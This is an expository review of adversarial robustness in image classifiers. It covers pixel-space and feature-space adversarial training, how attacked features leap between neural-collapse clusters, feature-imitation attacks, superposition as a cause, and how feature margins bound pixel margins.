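# Adversarial directions in a classifier's penultimate features, and adversarial training in feature space

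## Features, heads and adversarial training

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Neural networks classify ordinary photographs very well, but small, well-chosen changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make them misclassify a picture. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which the developer alters the training images in the same way and trains the network to classify them correctly. In a smaller body of work, researchers instead perturb the features, which are the numbers a network computes on the way from pixels to scores. This takes much less computation, but it is less clear whether it makes a network harder to fool, since a real attacker can change only the pixels.

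### A classifier in two parts

It helps to write the classifier f as two functions, one applied after the other:

f(x) = g(h(x))

Here x is the image, h is the feature extractor (or backbone), which turns the image into a feature vector, and g is the head, which turns that vector into class scores. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses the same split, as does most of the literature, though the letters vary.

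The standard example is the ResNet, a family of convolutional networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the convolutional layers of a ResNet end in a 7 × 7 grid. Each grid position holds one number per channel, with 512 channels in the 18- and 34-layer versions and 2,048 in the versions with 50 layers or more. Global average pooling then averages each channel over the 49 positions, which leaves a vector of 512 or 2,048 penultimate features. One fully connected layer turns these features into class scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, He and colleagues used a narrower network with 64 penultimate features.

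Cutting the network at the penultimate layer makes the head g linear. It gives class k the score wₖ · z + bₖ, where z is the feature vector, and picks the class with the highest score. The boundary between any two classes is therefore flat in feature space, and any complexity it has in pixel space comes from h. An experimenter can also cut the network earlier, which makes g a small network. This may change what the experiment means even though the notation stays the same, so it matters where each study made its cut.

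### Attacks and their budgets

*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example for an image x with true label y, which is an image within distance ε of x to which the network assigns a label other than y. The number ε is called the budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure distance. In the ℓ∞ norm, which most CIFAR-10 experiments use, ε caps the change to each pixel value. The cap is usually 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A cap of 8/255 allows a change of eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range.

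The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and its common CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing every one by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length about 1.74. This exceeds the budget, but changing a few pixel values by more than 8/255 can stay within it.

To find an adversarial example, an attacker who has the network can compute how its loss L (the training error, usually cross-entropy) changes with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

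xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ]

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel outside the budget to its nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel starts at 120 on the 255-step scale, α is 2/255, and the gradient keeps pointing towards brighter values. Four steps take the pixel to 128, the limit of the budget. A fifth would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use a common training recipe of ten such steps from a random starting point inside the budget.

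Poorly chosen PGD settings make a defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which tests a defence without requiring users to choose these settings. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and maximise different losses, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary, and Square Attack, which queries the network without using gradients. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly against all four attacks, while clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack.

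PGD gives a higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by an amount that depends on the network. Bartoldson and colleagues put the gap at about one percentage point for the kind of model they train. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which studies one-step adversarial training, a network has 51.31% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. No fixed correction converts one figure into the other, which is a problem because many of the feature-space experiments report only FGSM or PGD.

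### Two training objectives

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. With θ for the network's weights, and the sum running over training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the pixel-space objective is:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(h(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ )

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation δᵢ within the budget that gives the highest loss, with the weights fixed. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In practice, PGD is used for the inner maximisation and only approximates the maximum.

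The one-step approximation can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that a network trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 had 84.89% clean accuracy but 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same recipe at 4/255 still gave 61.58% under AutoAttack. At 8/255, the network had learned to resist only the one-step attack used in training.

Feature-space adversarial training, also called latent adversarial training, has this objective:

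min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(h(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ )

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, set the two formulas side by side. The formulas differ only in the position of the perturbation δᵢ, which latent adversarial training moves from inside h to outside it. The image enters the network unaltered, h computes its features, and the attack changes those features.

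One reason to attack features instead of pixels is that it takes less computation. Every PGD step on pixels needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one. A step on features needs only the layers above the perturbed features. At the penultimate layer of an ImageNet ResNet-18, the only weights above are a 512 × 1,000 matrix, which takes 512,000 multiplications to apply, compared with the 1.8 billion operations that He and colleagues count for the full network. Ten attack steps there add very little computation. Attacking a layer closer to the pixels saves less.

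The gradient is also simple enough to write out. For a linear head with softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature vector z is

∇L = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) wₖ

where pₖ is the probability the network gives class k, and yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Following it moves the features away from the true class's weight vector and towards an average of the other classes' weight vectors, with the likeliest wrong classes counting most. This is an adversarial direction in its plainest form.

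The other reason is the hope that perturbing features might test the distinctions that matter for the class, including ones that no pixel attack tried in training would reach. Pixel space is vast and most of it is irrelevant to the task, whereas Casper and colleagues describe the representations in later layers as more compressed, abstract and structured. They wanted to protect against unforeseen failures, and they say explicitly that they did not have in mind an attacker with access to the features.

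Moving the perturbation from pixels to features creates two difficulties for defending against pixel attacks. First, training may spend effort on feature vectors that no attacker can produce, since Casper and colleagues note that some feature vectors correspond to no real input. This is an advantage for their purpose because it widens the search. Second, a faint pixel change may move the features well outside the ball of radius ε that training covered. How far the features move for a given pixel change depends entirely on h.

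The budget is also harder to interpret because features, unlike pixels, have no fixed range. If training doubles every output of h and halves the weights of a linear g, the classifier's outputs stay the same, but a feature perturbation of size ε changes them half as much as before. Individual features also differ in scale, so Casper and colleagues tried a normalised distance as well as the plain one, but found no clear difference in results.

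Training only the head, with h frozen, does not change the set of feature vectors that an attacker can reach by altering the pixels. It can only move the flat boundaries between classes. If the reachable sets of two classes already overlap, no boundary can separate them.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box test, the attacker has the complete model, which Liu and colleagues take to mean its architecture and weights. In a black-box test, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, according to the survey *Adversarial Training* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024). A gray-box test lies in between. In the typical case here, a developer downloads a public backbone and trains a private head on it, and the attacker has the backbone but not the head. Papers use "gray-box" loosely, so a gray-box result is of little use without a list of what the attacker had.

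Robust accuracy is a classifier's accuracy under the worst perturbations within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack may succeed where the tested ones failed. Withholding part of the model from the attacker loosens this bound, and some defences loosen it by accident. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers using AutoAttack, certain designs make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust. The leaderboard excludes defences that rely on randomness or on an optimisation loop at test time because, as Huang and colleagues explain, attacks adapted to the specific defence often break them.

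Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, a component inserted into an already robust network, suppresses small deviations of the network's features from their mean. Adding it to the strongest network on RobustBench appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack that used a smooth approximation of MeanSparse to compute gradients reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below the original 73.71%. On a second network, MeanSparse raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack reduced it to 68.94%. A white-box test of a network trained on perturbed features therefore has to attack the backbone and head together, starting from the pixels, and account for anything unusual the defence has added.

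### How well pixel-space training does now

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the undefended network on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The 2018 entry that established PGD training has 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. About 75% is a fair benchmark for robust accuracy. The highest figure for a conventionally trained network is 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy, reported in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025). That network is not on the leaderboard, where the best entry is Bartoldson and colleagues' network at 73.71%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names the MeanSparse network as the most robust at 75.28%, but the tailored attack lowered that figure.

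Perfect robustness at this perturbation budget is probably impossible, even for people. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study in which people classified the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From the results, they estimated that human accuracy on AutoAttack images levels off near 90%. In roughly one case in ten, the perturbation had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fitted.

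Bunzel compared the leaderboard's defended CIFAR-10 networks at this budget with undefended networks of the same or a closely related architecture, and found the defended networks 7.59 points less accurate on clean images on average. Much of the interest in feature-space training comes from the prospect of avoiding this substantial loss.

However, 75% is too high a standard for most of the feature-space experiments. Wu and colleagues trained a large vision transformer with 50 million synthetic images, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million. Scores are much lower without synthetic data. Huang and colleagues report 55.27% for standard adversarial training of a WideResNet-34-10, a wide variant of the ResNet, and 57.71% with their own method added. For a plain ResNet-18 without extra data, the best score on RobustBench is 52.48%.

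## What adversarial images do to the class clusters

If training continues long after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images, its penultimate features settle into a very regular pattern, which Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 and named neural collapse. This pattern is a useful baseline for studying attacks because it gives each class a definite place in feature space, so researchers can measure where an attacked image ends up.

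### Neural collapse

Suppose there are C classes with equally many training images. Let μ_c be the mean feature vector of class c and μ_G the mean over all classes. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, reviews the research and defines four properties that networks approach in this late phase of training:

1. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean, so the spread within a class tends to zero.
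2. The centred class means, μ_c − μ_G, become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle, arccos(−1/(C − 1)). This arrangement is called a simplex.
3. The head's weight vector for each class, w_c, comes to point in the same direction as μ_c − μ_G.
4. The network's prediction comes to agree with a simpler rule, which picks the class whose mean is nearest.

The angle between class means follows from centring, which makes the means add up to zero. If the C class means each have length 1 and every pair has inner product a, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)a. Setting this to zero gives a = −1/(C − 1), which is the cosine of the angle. The angle is 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 degrees for ten and just under 91 degrees for a hundred. No other arrangement puts every pair of means further apart.

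Ordinary networks are easy to fool, even though their features collapse into tight clusters separated by wide gaps that seem hard to cross. Papyan and colleagues originally suggested that this collapse helps against adversarial attacks.

### Where attacked features land

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined this apparent contradiction in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG11 and a ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Training ran for 400 epochs, long enough to fit every training image. They then ran ten steps of PGD at 8/255 against the complete network, changing only the pixels of the training images, and recorded the resulting penultimate features.

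As a control, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the pixels. This noise is typically as long as the longest perturbation the attack could use. Any difference between their effects must therefore come from the direction of the change, not its size.

The noise barely disturbed the clusters. The attack reduced accuracy to zero, and when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked features by true class, they found neither tight clusters nor a simplex.

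The order reappeared when they grouped the same features by the class the network had wrongly predicted. For each predicted class, the mean of the attacked features pointed in almost the same direction as the mean of that class's clean features. They call this "cluster leaping". They note that 0.2 radians is 11.4 degrees, while the clean means are 96 degrees apart. The attacked features did not reproduce the original pattern perfectly, since their means varied in length and the network assigned many more images to some classes than to others.

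An earlier paper, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported a similar pattern in the last convolutional layer. Many attacked images lay unusually far from real images of their own class, and the great majority lay closer to the target class.

An untargeted attack only raises the loss on the true class, which it could do by pushing the features into empty space, so it was not obvious in advance that they would land in another class's cluster. The gradient formula for a linear head partly explains why they do. Once one wrong class j has nearly all the probability, the gradient with respect to the features is close to w_j − w_y, where y is the true class. In a collapsed network this is parallel to μ_j − μ_y, so the adversarial direction at the penultimate layer points from the true class's mean towards the mean of class j. A pixel attack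 can only move the features in ways that the backbone h allows, but the small angles suggest that h allows this movement quite freely.

Su and colleagues also ran targeted attacks designed to remove the imbalance between classes, pushing images of class 1 towards class 2, class 2 towards class 3, and so on, with the last class pushed towards the first. Every attack succeeded. The attacked means were again equally spaced in angle and close in direction to the clean means, but they still differed in length, and the individual features were more scattered around them. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

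Training a new head on a frozen, undefended backbone looks unpromising, because the features of attacked frog images lie near those of clean truck images. A head more flexible than a linear one might separate them using the uneven lengths and extra scatter, but there is little else to distinguish them.

It also makes the feature-space budget hard to choose. In a ten-class simplex, the distance between two class means is about 1.5 times the length of a centred mean. A ball around one class mean that is large enough to cover the whole shift in features also contains the neighbouring means, where the original label is wrong. A smaller ball leaves out many of the features that the pixel attack produces.

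These measurements describe only training images. Earlier work had found that neural collapse does not hold on test images, and Su and colleagues confirmed this. Test images form looser clusters, so their adversarial versions probably move less neatly from one cluster to another.

### Robust networks with and without collapse

Su and colleagues trained the same two architectures with pixel-space adversarial training, updating all the weights, until the networks classified every training image correctly both with and without an attack. The clean and attacked features each collapsed to a simplex. The two simplices coincided, although the attacked features were more spread out around their means.

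The angle between clean and attacked means rose and then fell during training. Early on, the network had learned so little that an attack had little to disrupt. As clean clusters formed, attacks began to move features between them, and further training then brought the attacked features back. The result was much weaker on test images, where robust accuracy was below 40% and the attacked features did not form a simplex.

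A related method called TRADES gave a quite different picture. Its loss is

L(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x), f(x′) )

where x′ is the attacked image and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The first term rewards accuracy on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the prediction under attack, and β, which Su and colleagues set to 6, controls the balance. TRADES also produces robust networks, and both terms of its loss approached zero on the training data. However, the measures of collapse stayed roughly ten times higher than after adversarial training (higher values mean less collapse), and the class means did not approach a simplex.

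The shape of the clean clusters is poor evidence of robustness, because an ordinary network can collapse without being robust, and TRADES can produce a robust network that doesn't collapse. This also applies to methods that deliberately push the clusters apart.

### The drift from layer to layer

Attacked images move to the wrong cluster gradually across the layers. Su and colleagues computed class means at each layer of the ordinary networks and classified images by the nearest mean. In the early layers, this rule correctly classified about 40% of attacked images in both the training and test sets, even though the full network had misclassified the attacked training images. The attacked features in these layers were as tightly clustered as the clean ones.

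In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the drift in more detail and tried to use it as a defence. They measured the cosine similarity between an image's features and each class mean after each residual block (a group of layers in a ResNet). Clean images became steadily more similar to their own class with depth, while attacked images started near the right class and moved to a wrong one, diverging most sharply in the last few layers.

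Their defence trains no new weights. It averages the similarities over several layers and flags an image as attacked if its best match to any class falls below a threshold. Unflagged images get the network's usual prediction. For flagged images, three of the earlier blocks vote, each choosing the class with the most similar mean. On CIFAR-10, with a 20-step AutoPGD attack (the self-tuning form of PGD) at 8/255, Sun and colleagues report these accuracies:

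| Method | ResNet-20, clean | ResNet-20, attacked | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.03% | 4.91% | 92.24% | 4.9% |
| Pixel-space adversarial training | 77.64% | 52.94% | 78.48% | 50.74% |
| Layer-by-layer method | 82.77% | 44.17% | 80.01% | 46.1% |

Sun and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness that other researchers have overlooked. They made the attacked images by targeting the plain network's final output, not the earlier blocks or the detector. This is a gray-box test of the layer-by-layer method, in which the attacker knows the network but not the defence built on it. The adversarially trained network, by contrast, was judged on the same output that the attack targeted. Sun and colleagues also chose the threshold and the voting layers by looking at attacked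 images, although they say the method uses no prior information about attacks.

The same caution applies to the 40% figure from Su and colleagues, who warn against comparing it directly with the corresponding figure for adversarially trained networks. Early layers still hold useful information about the true class after an attack on the final layer, but this does not establish how much would survive an attack on the early layers.

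Attackers can target intermediate layers. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, trained small classifiers to recognise each class from the features at a chosen layer of an ImageNet network. They then perturbed images, within a limit of 16/255, until these classifiers recognised the target class. The attack worked best on layers in the middle of the network, and it transferred to networks the attacker had no access to. A ResNet-50 assigned the target class to 30.9% of the images made on a DenseNet-121, compared with 2.2% for the best attack on the output scores.

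### Imitating another image's features

An attacker can also aim at the features of one particular image. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) start with a source image x_s, which the attacker will alter, and a guide image x_g, whose features the attacker wants to copy. The altered image x′ solves this problem:

minimise ‖h(x′) − h(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x_s‖∞ ≤ 10/255

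The attack's objective uses no class label or classification head. Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network with 4,096 penultimate features. In 100 random pairs of source and guide images, CaffeNet assigned the altered image the guide's class 95 times and never the source's. Several other networks assigned it the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

The altered images also lay among the guide's neighbours in feature space. For 71% of the CaffeNet pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours, and for 95% they shared at least two. In two further statistical tests, the altered features looked like typical natural features from that region.

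Images made with an older attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, tended instead to lie away from their nearest neighbours. This may be simply because the attack stops at the smallest successful change, which need not move the features far past the class boundary. By contrast, an attacker who copies a natural image's features may leave nothing unusual for a defence that looks for odd feature vectors to detect.

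This also matters when the head is private, because an attacker can run the optimisation with only the public backbone. If the altered image's features are close enough to the guide's, any head that classifies the guide correctly is likely to give the altered image the same label.

Sabour and colleagues also aimed the attack at different layers. At 10/255, targeting the penultimate layer reduced the distance to the guide's features to 12% of its original value on average, while targeting the second convolutional layer reduced it only to 66%. Early layers therefore seem harder to move, even when the attacker targets them directly. This somewhat supports the idea behind the layer-by-layer defence, but not its reported accuracy.

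The attack also worked on an untrained network with random orthonormal weights, again reducing the distance at the penultimate layer to 12% of the original. Attacks based on a linear approximation of the network around the source image never reduced the distance below about 80%, so that approximation could not explain the effect. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be partly responsible.

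The method was less reliable on small images and handwritten digits. It worked for some CIFAR-10 images, but others needed a budget so large that traces of the guide became visible. This may be because a CaffeNet input has 154,587 pixel values for the attacker to adjust, about fifty times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The near-perfect imitation on ImageNet therefore may not carry over to the CIFAR-10 networks used in most feature-space experiments.

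### Superposition as an explanation

Researchers still disagree about why such small pixel changes move the features so far. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that a network is most vulnerable along the same directions in pixel space that it uses to classify. In one example, adding a mild diamond pattern to a picture of a deer makes a CIFAR-10 network classify it as a frog, and the pattern has much the same effect on other images. They conclude that suppressing a network's response to these directions must lower its accuracy.

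A more recent proposal is that the cause lies in how networks store information. It assumes that a network represents each property of an image, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in its feature space. (The literature calls these properties "features", but they are not the coordinates of the feature vector.) A layer with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. But if most properties are absent from most images, the network can store many more than m by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one property slightly activates others. Interference is usually small, but an attacker can activate many properties at once so that their small effects add up.

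Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on a toy problem in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The input is a list of numbers divided into groups, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear encoder W compresses the list into m dimensions, and a linear decoder produces the class scores. Because the correct class is always known, they could exclude perturbations that changed it.

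In this setting the best attack has an exact formula. Let v_s and v_t be the directions that represent the source and target classes. A perturbation δ of the input changes the gap between the two class scores by (v_t − v_s)ᵀWδ. For a fixed length of δ, this is largest when

δ ∝ Wᵀ(v_t − v_s)

Multiplying the adversarial direction in feature space, v_t − v_s, by Wᵀ gives the changes to the input. If all the class directions are perpendicular, only the inputs of the source and target classes change. With superposition, the inputs of unrelated classes also change, which makes the perturbation look arbitrary.

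PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. This agreement is only weak evidence for the role of superposition, because the gradient of a linear network has this form with or without it. Better evidence comes from varying the amount of compression. When Stevinson and colleagues gave every class its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. With two dimensions and a budget of 0.5, robust accuracy fell from 100% for two classes to 24.9% for eight, while clean accuracy stayed above 99%.

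An independent replication in 2026 reproduced the main toy results, including the decline in robust accuracy as compression increases. Without superposition, attacks in the replication still followed the optimal direction but usually failed to cross the boundary.

The theory may also explain why attacks made on one network often fool another. Between separately trained toy networks, 94% of attacks transferred when correlated inputs led the networks to similar arrangements, compared with 18% when the inputs were uncorrelated.

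The evidence from real image classifiers is much thinner. Stevinson and colleagues froze a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced its head with one that first compressed the features to 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. At a small ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, the network kept 62% of its clean accuracy with two dimensions and 82% with ten, which fits the theory. But relieving the crowding among classes at the last layer did very little against stronger attacks. Ten dimensions are enough to give each of the ten classes its own direction, yet the network with ten kept only 10.5% of its clean accuracy at a budget of 0.05 and 0.2% at 0.1.

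Superposition is not the only possible cause either. Stevinson and colleagues, who describe it as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, trained a small network to add whole numbers modulo 113. The network represented the numbers as sines and cosines in perpendicular directions, without superposition, but was still easy to attack. Because the researchers knew its method, they could construct perturbations by hand that were only about 1.3 times as large as the ones PGD found.

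Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that compress 100 properties into 20 dimensions, they found that more superposition made the networks more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect in real networks, and only indirectly. They compared ImageNet ResNet18s with different amounts of adversarial training, using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to rebuild a layer's features from a small number of active components. The more robust the ResNet18, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt its features, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Another possible explanation, though they say they can think of none, is that the features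 of more robust networks vary along fewer directions, which would also make them easier to rebuild, however the network stores its properties.

Crowding among the classes at the penultimate layer cannot explain the leaps in the ResNet18 that Su and colleagues studied, because a simplex of ten class means needs only nine dimensions and the standard ResNet18 has 512 penultimate features. If superposition is responsible, the interference must involve properties finer than the classes, probably in earlier layers. Testing this would require changing the amount of superposition in a real network and measuring its robustness, and Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for doing so.

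## How a margin in feature space relates to a margin in pixels

A classifier's margin on an image is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. In pixel space, nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size, and an attack gives only an upper bound. In the space of penultimate features, a one-line formula gives the margin because the head is linear. Feature-space training acts on the feature margin, so its value as a defence depends on how closely the pixel margin tracks the feature margin.

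### The distance to a boundary

Let z be the features of an image that the network correctly assigns to class y, and let j be any other class. The difference between their scores is

m_j(z) = (w_y − w_j) · z + b_y − b_j

The boundary between the two classes consists of the points where this difference is zero. It is flat and perpendicular to w_y − w_j. Moving straight towards it by a distance t lowers the score difference by t‖w_y − w_j‖, so the distance from z to the boundary is

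d_j(z) = m_j(z) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

The feature margin is the smallest of these distances over all the wrong classes. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for other norms. For the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each feature separately, the divisor becomes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_y − w_j.

The same algebra gives the worst-case perturbation. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, no perturbation can lower the score difference by more than ε‖w_y − w_j‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and this one lowers it by exactly that amount:

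δ = −ε (w_y − w_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

When there are only two classes, the cross-entropy loss depends on nothing but the score difference, so this δ also maximises the loss. Feature-space adversarial training of a linear head then needs no PGD. The loss on each attacked example is

log(1 + exp(−m_j(z) + ε‖w_y − w_j‖))

which is the ordinary loss after subtracting ε‖w_y − w_j‖ from the score difference.

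With more than two classes, we can still use the formula to check whether any perturbation within the budget can change the prediction, by comparing ε with each d_j. But it no longer gives the perturbation with the highest loss, because cross-entropy depends on the scores of all the wrong classes, and a step that raises one score may lower another.

The ten-class simplex from neural collapse is a convenient example. Let every class mean have length 1, let each weight vector equal its class mean, and leave out the biases. The cosine between any two means is −1/9, so the distance between them is √(2 + 2/9), or 1.491. At the mean of class y, the score for y is 1 and every other score is −1/9, a difference of 1.111. Dividing this difference by 1.491 gives a distance to the boundary of 0.745, which is halfway to the next mean. A worst-case perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the score difference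 by 0.5 × 1.491, or 0.745, which leaves 0.366. The prediction stays the same, but a worst-case perturbation longer than 0.745 would change it.

### From feature distance to pixel distance

To carry a feature margin back to pixels, we need to know how far a pixel change can move the features. The Lipschitz constant of the extractor h is the smallest number L for which

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

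holds for every pair of images. If the feature margin is d, an attacker must move the features at least that far to change the prediction, and a pixel perturbation of length r moves them by at most Lr. Therefore

pixel margin ≥ d / L

In the ten-class example, d is 0.745 at a class mean. For this bound to guarantee the prediction there against the common ℓ2 pixel budget of 0.5, L would have to be at most 1.49. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, so L would have to be at most 0.43. An extractor with a large L can separate clusters widely and still give almost no protection, which fits the leaps between clusters that Su and colleagues observed.

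The bound is usually far too pessimistic, because L reflects the steepest change anywhere in pixel space. It is also hard to compute. Nern, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, avoid L by using the largest feature shift at the image in question. They prove that the prediction cannot change within the pixel budget if

max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ min over j ≠ y of d_j(h(x))

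They tested this on a backbone that had been adversarially trained in pixel space on CIFAR-100. They froze it, trained a new linear head for CIFAR-10, and attacked the combined network by perturbing the input pixels. The condition held for 13.4% of the test images, all of which kept their labels under attack. The network's robust accuracy was 42.2%, so the condition missed about two thirds of the images that the network still classified correctly under attack. It can miss such images because the largest shift an attacker can cause need not point towards the nearest boundary. They also estimated that shift with an attack, which may not find the true maximum, so even the 13.4% is not a strict guarantee.

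How far the features move also depends on the kind of image. For a robust ImageNet backbone, Nern and colleagues found that the largest feature shift averaged 1.27 on ImageNet images, 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images and 53.2 on enlarged Fashion-MNIST images (small pictures of clothing). With new linear heads, robust accuracy was 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training had made the extractor stable on images like those it was trained on, but not on very different ones.

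### Why a fixed feature budget proves little

In the ten-class example, doubling the features and halving the head's weights doubles the distance d between each class mean and the boundary, from 0.745 to 1.491. After a feature perturbation of length 0.5, the remaining score difference is 0.738 instead of 0.366. This rescaling makes the network look much more robust in feature space, but it also doubles L, so d / L is unchanged and pixel attacks work exactly as before.

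Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, describe the general form of this freedom, crediting earlier work. In a network with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero), multiplying one layer's weights by a positive factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor does not change the network's function.

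If training updates h while the feature budget stays fixed, it can lower the feature-space adversarial loss by scaling up the features. A loss lowered this way is not evidence of robustness to pixel attacks. Setting the budget as a fraction of the distance between class means, and updating it during training, prevents this. Freezing h also prevents it, but has a drawback discussed below.

### How well the two margins agree

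Rescaling does not change how the images rank by margin, so the two margins can still be compared by rank. Ngnawé and colleagues did this for 32 networks adversarially trained in pixel space, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. They estimated the pixel margins of 10,000 test images using the FAB attack with no limit on perturbation size. In place of the feature margin, they used the gap between the two highest scores, which is proportional to the feature margin if all the weight vectors are equally far apart, as they are in neural collapse.

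Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 networks and was 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. The network with 0.43 was the third most robust of the CIFAR-10 networks, so the margins can agree poorly even in a robust network.

A small Lipschitz constant L doesn't guarantee that the two margins rank images in the same order either. It limits each image's feature margin to L times its pixel margin, but an image with a larger pixel margin than another can still have a smaller feature margin. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the margins agree when h roughly preserves distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead straight to the boundary. They find this plausible because both margins also correlated with the distance between an image's features and those of its closest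 adversarial example.

For the two exceptions, a small network trained to predict the pixel margin from the penultimate features raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62, so the features held information about the pixel margin that the score gap did not capture. Complete neural collapse would erase this information, because all the images in a class would have the same features, and hence the same feature margin, however much their pixel margins differed.

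These results are encouraging for feature-space methods that start from a robust extractor. They don't apply to ordinary networks, where almost every image lies so close to a boundary in pixel space that pixel margins vary too little for the feature margin to predict much. The results are also correlations across images in trained networks, so training that enlarges the feature margin may not enlarge the pixel margin.

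### What freezing the extractor rules out

The limit that a frozen extractor places on a linear head applies to every other kind of head too. This follows from the definitions alone. Suppose an attacker can alter a frog image x, within the pixel budget, so that its features coincide with those of an unaltered truck image x′:

h(x + δ) = h(x′)

Then g(h(x + δ)) = g(h(x′)) for every head g, so a head that labels the truck correctly must also label the attacked frog "truck". This holds whether g is a single layer, a deep network or an adapter that reworks the features before classifying them, and regardless of how g was trained.

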